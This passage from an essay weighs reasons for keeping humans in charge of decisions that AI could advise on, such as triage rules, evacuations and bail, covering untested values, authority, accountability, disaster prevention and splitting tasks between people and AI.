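The argument goes further for values than for forecasts, because later events may never reveal that a value was mistaken. Suppose a hospital that has never run out of ventilators has always treated patients in the order they arrive. In an epidemic, it has one ventilator for every three patients who need one. Its doctors may feel strongly that the usual order is still fair, or that it is now monstrous, but they have never had to rely on either feeling to make such a choice. No later result will show which feeling was right in the way that a death count shows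 that a forecast was wrong. If an AI also supplies persuasive arguments for one rule, the doctors may adopt a view that they would reject after calmer thought.

One reply is that people can change their values for good reasons, by arguing with one another and seeing how a rule works in practice. Ordinary moral views have changed greatly in this way. But such changes often take years, and people in an emergency may have only an afternoon to decide.

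A different reply is that an AI is in no better position, because language models learned from what people wrote, so their values are at least as untested as ours. This seems right. The argument therefore doesn't give a reason to hand decisions to machines, but it does remove a reason to assume that a decision is safe because a person approved it.

People may also have an advantage because their choices vary. Thousands of doctors in different hospitals will not all choose the same rule, as thousands of copies of one model probably will, so the other doctors can learn from the worst choices. This advantage shrinks if every doctor consults the same model, or if human nature leads them all to the same mistake.

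If Dai is right, the sensible response is to gain time and keep options open. The hospital could adopt a rule for one week and review it with people who did not write it. That would help whoever makes the decision, but some decisions can't be undone, and Dai warns of the risk in those without suggesting how to address it.

### Reasons for human control besides accuracy

Someone could accept all this and still want a person to decide. Liu and colleagues don't recommend replacing people in any way, and note that many researchers want humans to make the final decision about defendants and patients for ethical and legal reasons. These reasons don't depend on the person being right more often.

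Apart from reliability, the most basic reason to leave a decision to a human is authority. If voters elect a mayor whose powers include ordering an evacuation, a forecaster with a better record, whether a machine or a professor, doesn't acquire the right to give that order. An evacuation trades a risk to some people's lives against the homes, jobs and health of others, and residents can remove a mayor who makes that trade badly.

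*The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (Schneier, 2025) separates questions of fact from questions of value. Schneier would take a more accurate AI "in a second" to tell whether a tumour is cancerous. But he thinks people should settle questions such as immigration policy, where values conflict and no single answer is right. On questions of fact, he expects any advantage of human-machine teams to be temporary. For a while, a good chess player with a good computer could beat either alone, but now the best computer wins.

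In a new situation, facts and values are hard to separate. Somebody has to decide which outcomes an AI should forecast, and that choice reflects what people care about. If a model predicts deaths from an epidemic but not lost schooling, that omission shapes the decision before anyone has discussed values. People's moral judgments are also erratic. One reader of Schneier's essay replied that the human answer often depends on whether it comes before or after lunch. This is a good reason to doubt that people judge values well, but it doesn't show that the choice shouldn't be theirs.

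People could also exercise their authority in advance by setting rules for machines to apply. Schneier imagines machines that do this and send the hard cases back to people. The rules would not foresee unprecedented cases, so people would receive the cases on which their own judgment has been tested least. The argument for this arrangement should therefore rest on human authority rather than on a promise of better decisions.

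Accountability is a separate reason to include a human. After a harmful decision, the people it affected may want someone to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. A defendant held in jail can reasonably ask a judge why. An AI can produce an explanation, but it can't be dismissed from office or pay damages.

The usual objection is that a person's signature may provide only the appearance of accountability. A reviewer who has to approve 200 recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will take the blame for mistakes that nobody could have caught in that time. Requiring human help also doesn't make it available, as the Waymo backlog showed. The law could instead hold the company that chose to use the AI responsible, without requiring a person to approve each decision. That may work well for compensation, but it works less well for the defendant, who wants a reason for the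 decision as well as payment if it was wrong.

Some people want a human in the loop mainly to prevent disasters. Average accuracy doesn't capture this benefit, which depends on what the person can detect. In the familiar cases of the override table, the person adds 27.5 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Suppose that one decision in 10,000 would be a disaster as bad as 1,000 ordinary mistakes, and that the person would stop half of these disasters. The person would then prevent harm equal to 50 ordinary mistakes per 1,000 decisions, which is more than the harm they add. If they could recognise only a quarter of the disasters, they would prevent harm equal to 25 mistakes, which is less than they add.

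Giving a person the power to stop the system, instead of asking them to judge each answer, would avoid many of the false alarms. But someone who rarely looks at the system may not know when to stop it, like a pilot who no longer follows what the autopilot is doing.

If a person must decide for any of these reasons, letting the AI decide alone is not an option, so the comparison with the better partner no longer matters much. The relevant comparison is between people with AI advice and people without it, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results, people with advice clearly decided better.

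Dividing the work between a person and an AI might help more than having both judge the whole case. The mayor could ask an AI how likely the river is to flood each district, send someone to check the levees, and then decide how much risk justifies an evacuation. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. These showed a small average gain over the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.22), but the interval, −0.42 to 0.87, includes a substantial loss.
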